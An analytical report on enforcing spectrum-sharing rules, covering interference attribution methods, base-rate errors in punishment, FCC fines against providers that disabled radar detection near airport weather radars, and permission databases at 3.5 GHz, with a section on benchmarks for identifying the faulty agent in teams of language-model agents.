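At 3.5 GHz, companies that entered the band as new sharers now make the arguments incumbents usually make. In 2020 bidders paid about $4.6 billion for priority licences in the band, which they would share with Navy radar. Cable companies, rural internet providers and businesses with private networks built systems around the band's low power limits. In August 2024 the FCC asked whether to raise those limits, a change that large mobile operators favoured. In October AT&T proposed moving the existing users to lower frequencies and auctioning the band for high-power service.

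Cable companies and rural providers fought through 2025 against proposals to allow higher-power transmissions and to auction spectrum. They argued that nearby high-power transmitters would drown out their own stations and that an auction would strand their investment. AT&T supported both proposals, although it defends its own microwave links against newcomers at 6 GHz.

The objection to higher power has a physical basis. Over an unobstructed path, a transmitter with four times the power reaches twice as far at the same signal strength, so fewer networks can use a channel without interfering with one another. The objection to an auction is mainly about money and the value of the services already running.

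In July 2025 Congress restored the FCC's authority to hold auctions and ordered it to sell more spectrum. The law put certain military frequencies off limits, but it neither protected the 3.5 GHz band nor required its sale. That left regulators to decide whether to sell the band and what its power limits should be.

### Telling a sound objection from a self-serving one

Regulators could test many claims of interference by switching the suspected transmitter on and off at times the incumbent does not know. If the incumbent's recorded losses follow the same schedule, the harm is real and the transmitter is one cause. If losses continue at the same rate while the transmitter is off, the cause is probably something else, perhaps the incumbent's own equipment.

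Such a test cannot settle objections about rare events, such as an unusual atmospheric layer or a power grid failure. For those, the incumbent would have to publish its model and the measurements behind it, so that newcomers could change an assumption and see whether the danger remained. In the white space dispute, anyone could look up the entry with a location in Lake Michigan, which was a large part of why NAB's complaint about the records was persuasive.

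The remedies an incumbent will accept also help show whether its concerns are genuine. NAB supported a fix that let white space devices keep operating, which suggests that it did care about location. Its request to suspend the databases is harder to justify, since nobody had shown widespread interference. The band-sitter case allows a similar check. An incumbent that leases airtime to a tenant with the same equipment and power as the newcomers it wants to exclude needs to show that the tenant gives way more reliably than they would.

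Even a sound objection may not justify the protection an incumbent wants. In Hellbourg's model, a quiet period benefits society only if its value to the telescope exceeds the combined cost to everyone who has to stop transmitting. Scientific value is hard to express in money, but an observatory can at least state which frequencies it needs, over what area and for how many hours. A regulator can weigh that request against the traffic it would displace.

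## Can harm be traced to the right agent?

Switching a suspected transmitter on and off can show whether it is causing an incumbent's losses, but someone must first choose which transmitter to test. A crowded band may contain dozens of candidates, and a penalty scheme depends on identifying the right one.

Suppose a radio gains 10 minutes of airtime each time it cheats. The regulator notices every incident and bans one of the 20 radios nearby. If it picks the culprit 80% of the time, a ban of 12.5 minutes cancels the gain on average. If it picks at random, the ban has to be 200 minutes, and 19 out of 20 bans fall on the wrong radio. Peer punishment also depends on identifying the culprit, and so does a permission database once a device ignores it.

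### Four ways to blame the wrong agent

The simplest mistake is to blame a bystander. Bustamante and colleagues explain that this is easy to do because the signal was meant for someone else's receiver, so the investigator may not know how to decode it. The signal also often arrives weak and distorted by reflections, and several transmitters may be using the frequency at once. A dense network of monitoring stations would help but would be too expensive, so the researchers suggest rewarding the owners of ordinary secondary radios for lending spare capacity to monitoring.

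An investigator may also blame one agent for harm that many caused together. Suppose an incumbent can tolerate 10 units of interference and three radios contribute 4 each. No radio exceeds the limit by itself, so a regulator looking for one that does will find none. But silencing any one of them would lower the total to 8 and end the harm, so a regulator looking for radios whose silence would have prevented it will identify all three.

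A cheating radio can also copy the identifier that an honest radio sends and transmit it near an incumbent. The investigator will then read the identifier correctly but blame the wrong owner.

Finally, the investigator may find the right radio but misunderstand why it transmitted. The radio's sensor may have failed to detect the incumbent. Bustamante and colleagues note that liability for a hardware or software fault may lie with someone else. Woyach's rule is to punish harm regardless of intent. This is easier to defend when the punishment is a short ban, which also stops the harm, than when it is a fine, which leaves the sensor broken.

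### Silence as a fingerprint

Sahai and colleagues proposed identifying each radio by the timing of its signal. Each radio has its own pattern of time slots in which it cannot transmit. The incumbent records which of its messages fail, and an investigator compares the failures with the patterns. If a message fails in a slot when radio A could not transmit, something other than A caused that failure.

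The silent slots are a permanent cost, since honest radios lose that airtime too, but having more of them makes attribution more reliable. A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Assume 100 radios with independent random patterns, one culprit and no other cause of failures. An innocent radio remains a suspect only if none of the harmful slots coincides with one of its silent slots. After k harmful slots, the expected number of innocent suspects is

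99 × (1 − share of slots that are silent)^k

The table shows how many harmful slots it takes to reduce that number to 0.01, which leaves at most a 1% chance that any innocent radio is still a suspect.

| Airtime each radio gives up | Harmful slots needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 916 |
| 5% | 180 |
| 10% | 88 |
| 20% | 42 |

Real links also lose messages for other reasons, so the investigator has to compare failure rates rather than clear a radio after a single failure in one of its silent slots. Suppose 2% of the incumbent's messages fail anyway, each radio is silent 10% of the time, and the culprit transmits whenever it can. If the culprit ruins every message it overlaps, the failure rate is 2% in the culprit's silent slots and about 90% in an innocent radio's. If it ruins only one in ten of those messages, the rates are 2% and about 11%, and the investigator needs many more observations to tell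 the radios apart.

Incumbents that seldom transmit are again the hardest to protect. If an incumbent is active in 0.5% of slots, a radio would have to cheat continuously for nearly 20,000 slots before the incumbent recorded 88 failures. The method can fail when many radios cause harm together, because the total interference may stay too high even when any one of them falls silent. It also depends on tamper-proof hardware, since a cheat that could adopt a neighbour's pattern would make the neighbour look guilty.

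### Sensing and stopping within a second

In *Sensing and Stopping Interfering Secondary Users*, Weldegebriel, Hellbourg and colleagues (2025) built and tested StopSec, a system in which every secondary radio adds an identifying watermark to its signal.

One argument is that regulators waste spectrum because they cannot stop interference once it starts. In the signal model behind this argument, keeping interference below a limit 95% of the time requires a safety margin of 16 decibels. Raising that to 99.99% of the time requires 37 decibels, which makes the exclusion area about 25 times as large. A regulator that could quickly stop the occasional culprit might accept the smaller margin.

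In StopSec, each secondary radio generates a random 26-bit pseudonym and records when it used the pseudonym and on which channel. The radio adds five error-correction bits and a seven-bit start marker, then sends one bit with each data packet. The radio's signal is made up of many narrow frequencies, and it reserves one of them for these bits, switching that frequency on and off in a known pattern. The incumbent's receiver can recover the bits just by measuring energy, even if the interference is only a tenth as strong as the background noise.

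The receiver discards any pseudonym that fails the error checks. It reports the others to a shared database, with the time, place and frequency. Secondary radios query the database regularly, and a radio leaves the band if it finds its own pseudonym there with matching details. The chance that a second radio is using the same pseudonym is about one in 67 million.

The researchers tested StopSec outdoors, with one rooftop radio as the incumbent and three others, 330 to 590 metres away, as secondary users. The paper is inconsistent about how quickly the system stopped interference. The abstract gives less than 150 milliseconds, but the results section reports an average of just under 270 milliseconds when the interference was stronger than about a sixth of the noise. For interference at a tenth of the noise, the introduction gives less than 650 milliseconds and the abstract gives a few seconds.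 When all three secondary users interfered at once, stopping them all took under ten seconds, still far less than the 300 seconds allowed for clearing a CBRS channel when a radar appears.

The watermark used between 0.4% and 1.5% of the secondary users' bandwidth and did not measurably increase errors in their data. A version that spread the watermark across the whole signal was easier for the incumbent to read but made the data harder to receive.

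The test also showed how easily an investigator who went by distance could blame the wrong radio. The system stopped the radios in order of signal strength at the incumbent. It stopped the one 590 metres away before the one 570 metres away because the nearer radio's signal lost more power on the way.

StopSec is better suited to stopping radios than to punishing them. Each radio chooses a new pseudonym after it finishes sending the old one, so nobody can use pseudonyms to link two offences by the same radio. This protects privacy, but a spectrum jail needs an identity that lasts as long as the sentence. The system also relies on radios to send a pseudonym and to leave when they find it in the database, so it deals with accidental interference but does little about radios that deliberately break these rules.

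Weak signals from many radios could also go unidentified. The receiver reports only pseudonyms it can decode, and the tests used no signal weaker than a tenth of the noise. Twenty radios, each at a twentieth of the noise, would together match the noise. That is four times the limit that protects microwave links at 6 GHz, and the receiver might not be able to identify any of them.

Weldegebriel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could capture an honest radio's pseudonym and retransmit it near the incumbent. The honest radio would then find its pseudonym reported and leave the channel, although it had done no harm there. They suggest rejecting pseudonyms that arrive later than the signal's travel time allows. That would require very precise timing, since a radio signal covers 600 metres in two microseconds and a fast relay might add little delay. They add that the attacker has to transmit,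 so investigators could locate it as they would a jammer.

### When most of those punished are innocent

Even an accurate test can lead to punishing mostly innocent agents if violators are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 agents break the rules, and a test catches 90% of violators but also flags 1% of the innocent. It flags 45 violators and about 100 innocent agents, so about 69% of those punished are innocent.

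A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's. The table assumes that the two tests have the same error rates and that the regulator punishes only agents that fail both.

| | Violators punished | Innocent agents punished | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 45 | 100 | 69% |
| Two independent tests | 40.5 | 1 | 2% |
| Two tests, where half the false flags have a shared cause | 40.5 | 50 | 55% |

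The second test lowers the probability of catching a violator from 90% to 81%, so the regulator would need slightly longer sentences. In the last row, both tests rely on the same faulty evidence, such as a wrong location in a database. Half of the innocent agents flagged by the first test then fail the second for the same reason, and most of those punished are still innocent.

Successful deterrence increases the share of punished agents who are innocent. If the number of violators falls from 50 to 5 and the regulator keeps using a single test, about 96% of those punished will be innocent. The regulator can lower this share by testing only agents that could have caused a known incident. If 20 radios are within range and one is responsible, about 17% of those punished under the same test will be innocent.

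Claims about accuracy need to include a false-flag rate. *'See Something, Say Something' Crowdsourced Enforcement of Spectrum Policies* (2016) reported that a network of volunteers' devices could detect violations with more than 90% accuracy and locate the source. But if 50 of 10,000 agents were violators, a test that never flagged anyone would be 99.5% accurate.

### Charging everyone

If the regulator cannot identify the culprit, it could penalize everyone who might be responsible. *Attack Prevention for Collaborative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Duan, Min and colleagues, 2011) models a "collision penalty" that an incumbent imposes on every secondary user in a network after a collision. The penalty could be money, lost airtime or help with relaying the incumbent's signal.

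They justify charging everyone partly on practical grounds. The incumbent may not know what each user's signal looks like, attackers can encrypt their transmissions, and identifying them takes time. They also argue that everyone shares responsibility because the users pool their sensor readings and decide together whether the channel is free. That argument is reasonable when the group's sensors miss the incumbent by mistake, but it fails when some members lie about their readings.

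In the model, a central computer collects a report of "busy" or "idle" from each user and declares the channel busy if even one user reports a signal. Attackers can listen to the honest reports before sending their own. When all the honest users report "idle", an attacker reports "busy", and the attackers transmit while the honest users wait. Duan and colleagues show that, without a further safeguard, honest users never get to transmit. They may also be penalized for the attackers' collisions with the incumbent if the honest sensors failed to detect it.

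Suppose one of 20 users gains 10 units by cheating, and the incumbent notices every collision. Charging every user 10 units cancels the cheat's gain, but the other 19 users pay 190 units. If a second user cheats at the same time, its own charge doesn't rise, because everyone is already paying. The incumbent collects 200 units, so it has a reason to welcome collisions, or invent them, whenever a lost message is worth less than 200 units to it.

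Duan and colleagues propose two safeguards, neither of which requires the central computer to identify the attackers. Both rely on the fact that if the incumbent suffers a collision after the computer has declared the channel busy, someone must have disobeyed. In the first safeguard, the computer punishes users directly, which prevents all attacks in the model. In the second, it ends the pooled sensing so that attackers cannot exploit it later. This is easier to arrange, but it cannot deter an attacker that plans to leave after one attack, and honest users also lose the benefit of pooling.

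A collective charge gives users a reason to watch one another, but it also gives honest users a reason to leave. It makes the most sense for a network with a single owner, who can find the faulty or dishonest radio and would pay the whole charge anyway.

### Finding the culprit in a team of language models

Researchers have measured attribution directly in teams of AI agents built on language models. The agents divide up a task, such as answering a question from web pages. If they fail, another model, the judge, reads the log and names the agent and step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the first benchmark for this problem, Who&When, which contains 184 failures labelled by experts.

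Later studies tried different ways of identifying the agent at fault. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) ran the failed task repeatedly and compared the runs. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked newer models directly, including Anthropic's Opus 5. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map how each step depended on earlier ones, then trace the error back to its source.

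| Method, tested on Who&When | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the whole log at once (2025) | 51–55% | 4–14% |
| Repeated runs (2025) | 58% | 29% |
| Opus 5, shorter logs (2026) | 67% | 51% |
| Opus 5, longer logs (2026) | 82% | 36% |
| Map of dependencies, best result (2026) | 72% | 53% |

Accuracy has improved, but a regulator that used the 72% method to decide which agent to punish would still blame the wrong one in more than a quarter of failures. Better ways of getting information from a model may reduce these errors. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models and found that it contained more information about the faulty step than the models' answers did. On the shorter logs, one model named the right step at most 14% of the time, while a classifier reading its activity identified it 48% of the time.

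Many of the mistakes involve blaming an agent that didn't introduce the error. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a team of agents looking for the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. A program correctly returned Braintree and Honolulu, an agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error passed into the final answer. Blaming whoever gave the final answer would miss the agent that misread the result. The paper's method checks how each agent used the information it received. Adding those checks improved step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in the four groups of failures where the effect was measured.

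Researchers also disagree about which agent counts as the culprit. Deng and colleagues look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the task. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blames a checking agent if it failed to catch a mistake it was supposed to catch. The same failure can therefore be traced to different agents under the two definitions. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labelled 289 logs differed about the faulty steps in up to about 60% of cases. One expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code. In and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single right answer make the models look worse than they are. Someone debugging a team can investigate several suspects, but sanctioning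 an agent requires a firmer answer.

High scores can also come from flaws in a benchmark. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators insert an error into each log. In one of its agent systems, the written reasoning stops right after the inserted error, so choosing the last step with reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those logs scored almost perfectly, then lost between 31 and 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without that training lost at most 9 points. Deng and colleagues' method, which was not trained on those logs, identified the right agent 85% of the time and the right step 80% of the time on Who&When Pro. Its much lower scores on the naturally occurring failures in Who&When are probably a better guide to real use.

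Xu and Gao tested another benchmark, which asks for all the faulty agents in a conversation. Blaming every agent, which resembles a collective penalty, scored 49% on a measure that gives partial credit, about the same as GPT-4.1's 50%. This measure obscures the harm of punishing innocent agents. GPT-4.1 identified exactly the right set of agents 21% of the time, compared with 1.5% for blaming everyone.

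These tests all start with a failed task and a log of what the team did. They do not measure how often a judge would accuse an agent when nothing had gone wrong, so they cannot provide the 1% figure used in the base-rate example.

### What an appeal needs

An agent can contest a decision only if the evidence still exists. StopSec deletes reports after the longest interval allowed between a radio's checks. This keeps the database small and stops old reports from affecting radios that have moved on, but an owner who complains an hour later might find no evidence to examine. An archive with restricted access would solve this. The system already authenticates and logs each new report, which would let a reviewer trace a report to the incumbent that sent it.

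The accused also needs records. A StopSec radio's record of the pseudonyms, times and channels it used could help show that an attacker had replayed one of those pseudonyms. Since the owner could alter this record, a reviewer should trust it only if the radio had stored a tamper-proof copy with someone else at the time.

For AI agents, the record must include each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. Chen and colleagues judged that developers could not reliably find the culprit from outputs alone in at least 21% of the Who&When cases. In their own set of 220 failures, a judge with complete records named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and background information about the system, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Re-running the task from the suspected step raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%, so a reviewer may also need a working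 copy of the system.

The reviewer should be free to conclude that several agents shared the blame, that the rule was at fault, or that the evidence is insufficient. The review should use separate evidence, such as another receiver's recording, because repeating the original test on the same data will repeat its mistakes.

Appeals take longer than interference can be allowed to last. A regulator could stop a suspected radio at once and decide later whether to impose a longer ban. If it finds that the radio didn't cause the interference, it can give back the lost airtime and erase the offence, so that a later offence isn't penalised more heavily as a repeat.

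The number of successful appeals will understate the number of mistakes, because few owners will contest a ban of several minutes. The regulator should therefore re-examine a random sample of its decisions. In the base-rate example, a careful review of 100 punished agents would find about 69 innocent ones, even if none of them had appealed.

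## Have fines deterred interference with weather radar?

Identifying the interfering radio helps little unless the penalty changes what operators do. The longest-running test of self-policing radios backed by fines is in the 5 GHz band. Since 2006 the FCC has approved unlicensed devices that share frequencies there with airport weather radar, provided each device detects the radar and leaves its frequency. Wireless internet providers mount many of these devices on roofs and towers to reach their customers. The FCC can fine a provider whose link still interferes with the radar.

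The radars serve 45 major airports and use frequencies between 5,600 and 5,650 MHz. They detect wind shear, a sudden change in wind speed or direction that can bring down an aircraft during take-off or landing. According to official figures cited in *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2010), wind shear contributed to at least 32 accidents and incidents between 1964 and 1986, before these radars existed, and more than 600 people died in them. Interference blacks out parts of the radar display, and weaker interference may corrupt the data without leaving a visible mark.

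### How a link listens for radar

A feature called dynamic frequency selection (DFS) protects the radars. If a provider sets a rooftop link to 5,610 MHz, the device must listen for 60 seconds before it transmits. If it detects no radar, it starts carrying traffic but keeps listening whenever it isn't transmitting. It must detect any radar signal stronger than roughly half a billionth of a watt, then leave the channel and stay off it for at least 30 minutes. If radars also use the new channel, the device must listen there for 60 seconds before transmitting.

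These interruptions give providers a reason to switch the feature off, since customers may lose service each time a link moves. Some hardware could also tune to radar frequencies it wasn't approved to use in the US, which gave providers in crowded areas more channels.

Even with DFS on, there is a trade-off between sending data and detecting radar. In the second of three reports titled *Case Study*, Carroll, Sanders and colleagues (2011) tested a device that let operators set how much of the time it transmitted. At 45%, it detected every burst of the test signal. At 75%, the setting its manual suggested, it detected 40% of them, and at the maximum of 95% it detected none.

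### San Juan, 2009

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the radars, learned of the interference in early 2009. That March, government engineers spent two weeks in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where the radar display showed interference in ten directions. They traced nine of these to unlicensed devices by combining the display with GPS maps and then searching rooftops and towers. Later tests showed that such tracing is difficult because one device can produce marks in several directions, some on the opposite side of the display, and sometimes none in its actual direction.

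Some of the San Juan devices had DFS switched on and still missed a radar signal at least 10,000 times stronger than the detection threshold. One model monitored the channel for 60 seconds, detected nothing and began transmitting on the radar's frequency. It detected the radar after three minutes in one trial and five in another. With its antenna facing away from the radar, it had detected nothing after 15 minutes. Yet the same model reliably detected the artificial signal used in FCC certification, whose pulses were spaced differently from the radar's.

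In laboratory tests, Carroll and colleagues found a certified device that detected neither the certification signal nor any imitation of the radar. It was running newer firmware than the version the FCC had approved, and an update from the manufacturer fixed the fault. A fine would have done little to prevent these failures, because a provider could buy a certified device, leave DFS on and still interfere without knowing it.

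Such failures were probably not the main cause of interference nationally. According to the FCC's *Revision of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules* (2016), most of the interfering devices were approved for a neighbouring band that did not require DFS, but had been illegally modified and were operating at high power in elevated locations without it. Fines could plausibly deter people from modifying and operating devices this way.

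### The Utah and Colorado providers

The FCC began with warnings. In July 2010 it advised providers within 35 kilometres of a radar to stay at least 30 MHz away from the radar's frequency. Complaints continued, and in 2011 the agency began seeking fines for first offences.

The Utah Broadband investigation was quick. According to the broadcast engineer Doug Lung, FCC agents and FAA staff used direction-finding equipment in Salt Lake City on October 5, 2010, and confirmed the next day that the signals came from two transmitters on the roof of a chemical company's building. Utah Broadband retuned the transmitters during the inspection.

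According to the FCC's *Directlink, LLC* (2014), agents investigating interference to Denver's radar traced a signal to a communications site on January 10, 2012. Two days later, with the provider Directlink's help, they confirmed that the company's equipment was responsible. Directlink changed the frequency remotely, and the FAA confirmed that the interference had stopped. TV Technology's *FCC Cites Skybeam for FAA 5 GHz Radar Interference* reports that agents also took two days to trace interference to another Colorado provider in September 2011, using a similar on-off test.

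The table also includes cases involving Rapidwave and AT&T from the same period. Rapidwave interfered with the Salt Lake City radar, according to TV Technology's *FAA Cites Unlicensed 5 GHz in Radar Interference Case*. AT&T's transmitter was in San Juan.

| Provider | Inspected | What was wrong | Fine proposed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah Broadband | October 2010 | DFS off, unapproved frequencies, excess power | $25,000 | Paid in full |
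| Rapidwave (Utah) | October 2010 | No working DFS, added high-gain antenna | $25,000 | $20,000 imposed in 2014 |
| AT&T (San Juan) | December 2010 | No working DFS | $25,000 | $25,000 imposed in 2012 |
| Skybeam (Colorado) | September 2011 | No working DFS | $15,000 | $12,000 imposed in 2014 |
| Directlink (Colorado) | January 2012 | DFS off, unapproved frequency | $25,000 | $20,000 imposed in 2014 |

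The FCC recorded Utah Broadband's payment. For the other four, its orders establish what the companies owed but not whether they paid.

Once in the field, agents found a transmitter within a couple of days, but fining its owner took years. Directlink was fined 25 months after the inspection, and Rapidwave after more than three years. The interference from those links had stopped long before, so the fines could only influence future behaviour.

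Directlink argued that it deserved a warning, and that a fine of $25,000 was significant for a small company but trivial for AT&T. The FCC replied that its earlier cases had put providers on notice. It did not reduce the fine for repairs made after its agents arrived, but took $5,000 off because Directlink had no previous violations.

### Towerstream's lawful equipment

Kelley Drye's *FCC Signals Intent to Take Strong Action against Unlicensed Broadband Operations* notes that the violations by Towerstream, which sold wireless internet service to businesses, did not involve DFS. Its devices were transmitting close to the radars' frequencies, and a radio always leaks some energy into neighbouring frequencies. In San Juan, Carroll and colleagues had measured a device tuned 10 MHz away from the radar that produced four times as much power in the radar's receiver as the receiver's own noise.

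The FCC first traced interference to Towerstream in June 2009, when it found that transmitters on the Empire State Building were affecting the radar for John F. Kennedy airport. According to TV Technology's *FCC issues forfeiture notice to Towerstream*, similar problems followed in Chicago, Miami and Fort Lauderdale that autumn. The company retuned its devices and set up automatic alerts for frequency changes. In 2010 it promised to "self police" the frequencies around the radars. Between August and October 2012, the FCC found Towerstream interfering again in New York, Miami and Fort Lauderdale.

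In August 2013 the FCC proposed fining Towerstream $202,000. According to CommLawBlog, the agency charged the company with operating seven devices without a licence and causing interference with six of them. It proposed the maximum of $16,000 each for 12 of these 13 violations, and $10,000 for the other, which was for using a frequency closed to such devices. CommLawBlog objected that the FCC was punishing the same act twice, since no licence was available for what Towerstream was doing in the radar band.

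Towerstream settled the case in 2016, almost four years after the violations. CommLawBlog's *FCC Works Its Will on the WISP, Part II* (2016) reported a payment of $40,000, with the remaining $162,000 due only if Towerstream caused the same kind of interference within three years. The FCC's own index entry, *Towerstream Corporation*, instead lists a $25,000 penalty and a $202,000 suspended penalty. On either account, Towerstream settled for a fifth or less of the original sum.

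The FCC's *TDWR and U-NII Devices* (2012) had warned that even a certified and correctly configured device must stop transmitting if it causes harmful interference. But a provider may not know about the interference unless someone reports it or the provider checks its frequencies against the radars' in advance. Towerstream had received warnings and had promised to make those checks, so its case is closer to negligence than to an honest accident.

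### Puerto Rico, ten years later

In August 2019 the FCC proposed fines of $25,000 each for Boom Solutions, Integra Wireless and WinPR, three providers that it accused of interfering with the San Juan radar. Eggerton reported in *FCC Cites WISPs for Alleged Interference with Weather Systems* that all three had turned off the feature that would have prevented the interference. The agency said these were the largest fines it could impose for the offence.

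FCC staff found two Boom Solutions devices with DFS off on November 6, 2018. The company said it had fixed the problem and asked for a lower fine because of its finances, but missed the deadline for providing evidence. In *CA Solutions, Inc. (d/b/a Boom Solutions)* (2020), the FCC imposed the full $25,000 fine almost 16 months after the inspection. WinPR never replied, and the FCC fined it the same amount in *WinPR, Inc* (2019). Neither order reports how agents located the devices, how long the search took, or whether the company later paid. The outcome for Integra Wireless is unclear.

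In another case, a false claim of compliance added little to the proposed fine. *FCC Enforcement Monitor* (Flick, Kessler and Wood, 2020) describes a provider that received a written warning in May 2018 and replied that all its equipment complied. A year later the FAA was still reporting interference, and investigators found the provider's devices with DFS off. The FCC proposed $10,000 for each of two violations, plus $5,000 because the provider had ignored the warning and made a false claim. The $25,000 total equalled Utah Broadband's 2011 fine for a first offence.

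The FCC has also proposed $25,000 fines for WiFi Services Caribbean and Buzzer Net over interference in San Juan, according to News is my Business' *2 Puerto Rico co.'s face $25K fines from FCC*.

### When a $25,000 fine is too small

Suppose a provider saves $1,000 a year by using an unlicensed link with DFS off instead of paying for a licensed one, and the fine for doing so is $25,000. The fine makes this unprofitable on average if the chance of being caught each year is above 4%, since 4% of $25,000 is $1,000.

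A provider with 50 such links would save $50,000 a year. Even if it were certain to be caught, it would still gain $25,000 that year if the FCC imposed a single $25,000 fine for all of them. The table compares these cases with three others, using penalties like those in the real cases.

| Situation | Saving per year | Cost if caught | Annual catch probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link, $25,000 fine | $1,000 | $25,000 | 4% |
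| One link, $20,000 fine two years later | $1,000 | $16,500 in today's terms | 6% |
| 50 links, one $25,000 fine | $50,000 | $25,000 | No probability is high enough |
| 50 links, $16,000 fine for each | $50,000 | $800,000 | 6% |
| 50 links, $25,000 fine plus a suspended $162,000 | $50,000 | $187,000 | 27% |

The second row assumes that the provider discounts future costs by 10% a year. The fourth applies only if the FCC finds and proves a violation on every link. The FCC found violations on seven devices in the Towerstream case and two in the Boom Solutions case, so a large provider could reasonably expect to pay for only a few. The last row applies only to a provider that has already settled one case, so a suspended penalty can deter only repeat offenders.

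Providers may have given the matter less thought than this calculation implies. Directlink ended its interference by moving to a frequency that its device was already approved to use. If that frequency served its customers equally well, the company had gained almost nothing by breaking the rule, and even a small risk of a fine should have deterred it. Carelessness would then explain the violation better than calculation, and a larger fine would help only if it made providers check their settings.

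### Three readings of the record

The best evidence that fines failed comes from San Juan. Since 2011 the FCC has fined or proposed to fine at least eight companies for interfering with the weather radar there. They include AT&T, the three providers from 2019 and an operator called CMARR, which received a warning in 2011 and a proposed $25,000 fine in 2014. The providers caught in 2018 had switched off the same safeguard that had come up in cases for years. But the number of cases also depends on how many links exist and how hard the FCC looks for violators. Eight offenders among a few dozen providers would suggest a much weaker deterrent than eight among several hundred.

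Fines may still have worked on the companies that received them. None of the five providers in the first table appears again in the later cases described here. But these companies fixed their equipment when FCC agents arrived, long before any fine was final, so the inspection may have been enough. One counterexample is the San Juan provider Ayustar, from which the FCC sought a higher fine in 2011 because it had already sanctioned the company for the same violations. Warnings have a poorer record, since Towerstream, CMARR and the provider warned in 2018 all faced proposed fines after their warnings.

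Higher fines could also make interference harder to find. In 2016 CommLawBlog repeated a complaint from industry veterans that companies used to report their own mistakes and ask the FCC for help, but had become more concerned with hiding them. The blog was somewhat sceptical of these recollections, and no figures support them. But companies do have an incentive to hide mistakes, because the FCC often needs a provider's cooperation to confirm the source of interference.

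Changes to device design may have done more than fines. *Case Study* (Carroll, Sanders and colleagues, 2012), the last of the three reports, proposed certification signals that match the real radars and include random variations, so that a device cannot pass by recognising a single pattern. In 2014 the FCC required manufacturers to ensure that users could not easily modify devices to operate outside their approved limits. This requirement addresses what the FCC identified as the main cause of the interference, and it works even if providers are unlikely to be caught. Manufacturers are also easier to find than rooftop transmitters. Wilkinson Barker Knauer's *Enforcement Newsletter* (2016) describes a settlement over the marketing of a Wi-Fi router that users could set to exceed the power limits.

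Inspectors were still finding devices with DFS off in 2018, which is a problem for this explanation. These may have been older models, since the new requirements governed what companies could certify, make, import and sell, and equipment already on rooftops could stay in use for years. If they were newer models, the design rule had also failed to keep DFS on.

Fines of around $25,000 were not enough to keep providers from switching off DFS, though the evidence doesn't show how much worse the interference would have been without them. The case for design changes is stronger, because they remove the temptation to switch off DFS and prevent some accidents, but there is no before-and-after measurement of their effect.

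### What data would settle the question

The most useful data would be the monthly hours of interference at each of the 45 radars since 2009 and the number of outdoor 5 GHz links nearby. If fines deter interference, interference per link should fall around an airport soon after the FCC punishes a local provider, including among providers it did not punish. If device design matters more, interference should fall at all the airports as older devices go out of use, whether or not anyone nearby has paid a fine.

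Investigators would also need to record the model, firmware version and approval date of every device they trace. Those records would show whether the devices found in Puerto Rico in 2018 predated the design rule, and would distinguish providers that switched DFS off from those whose equipment failed to detect the radar.

The FCC could estimate the catch probability by inspecting a random sample of rooftop links near airports each year. Complaints alone are not enough, because they leave out violators that nobody noticed. If 100 links in an area had DFS off and the agency normally caught two of them a year, the catch probability would be 2%, half of what would be needed for a $25,000 fine to deter in the one-link example. The agency could test whether fines add anything to inspections by returning unannounced to providers that had paid fines and to similar providers that had only been inspected.

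## Have databases protected incumbents in practice?

A permission database is meant to prevent interference, so there are few offenders or fines to examine. Supporters instead point to the lack of interference reports. That could mean that no harm occurred, or that harm occurred and nobody reported it. It could also mean that the database protected incumbents but was stricter than necessary, keeping newcomers off frequencies they could have used safely.

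### Too few white space devices to tell

The white space databases have hardly been tested. The registry had about 550 fixed devices in 2015 and fewer than 300 in 2023. Suppose each device has a 1-in-300 chance of causing harmful interference in a given year. With 300 devices, there is a 37% chance of a year without an incident. With 450,000 devices, roughly the number in the 3.5 GHz band, the same rate would produce 1,500 incidents a year. A clean record in the television channels is therefore weak evidence that the method would protect incumbents in a busy band.

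Ghosh attributes the small numbers mainly to regulatory uncertainty and the lack of a device market. It was unclear how the database business would work, and the rules took so long that manufacturers lost interest. Ghosh also considers a band for wearable medical sensors unsuccessful. The FCC had opened it to the sensors, which shared it with aircraft telemetry and needed a coordinator's permission.

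Strict detection thresholds are a less convincing explanation. They help explain why sensing failed, but devices that consulted a database did not have to meet them and still stayed rare.

The 6 GHz band avoided this shortage. According to Ghosh, low-power indoor routers, which need no database, started the market, and higher-power equipment controlled by a database then joined it.

Ghosh also reports that white space databases protected too much in some places and too little in others. They relied on predictions of each station's coverage and did not account for where people had television sets. A household just outside the predicted area might receive a watchable but unprotected picture, while an uninhabited hillside inside the area was fully protected.

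### Growth at 3.5 GHz

The 3.5 GHz band provides a much larger test. The first three figures in the table come from NTIA's analysis of data from the Spectrum Access Systems (SASs) that assign frequencies there.

| Date | Base stations | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | 129,782 | NTIA |
| January 2023 | 287,033 | NTIA |
| July 2024 | 400,403 | NTIA |
| May 2025 | 450,000 | Federated Wireless, a SAS administrator |
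| October 2025 | More than 422,000 | Spectrum for the Future, an advocacy group |

Fierce Network's *Is CBRS a victim of its own success?* gives the 2021 and 2024 counts. Lujan and Fischer (2026), two US senators who want the FCC to keep the band's current rules, cite the advocacy group's figure. That figure is lower than Federated's earlier one, perhaps because it counts only active stations, while Federated's counts every station deployed. NTIA's figures show that growth slowed from about 12% a quarter before January 2023 to about 6% afterwards.

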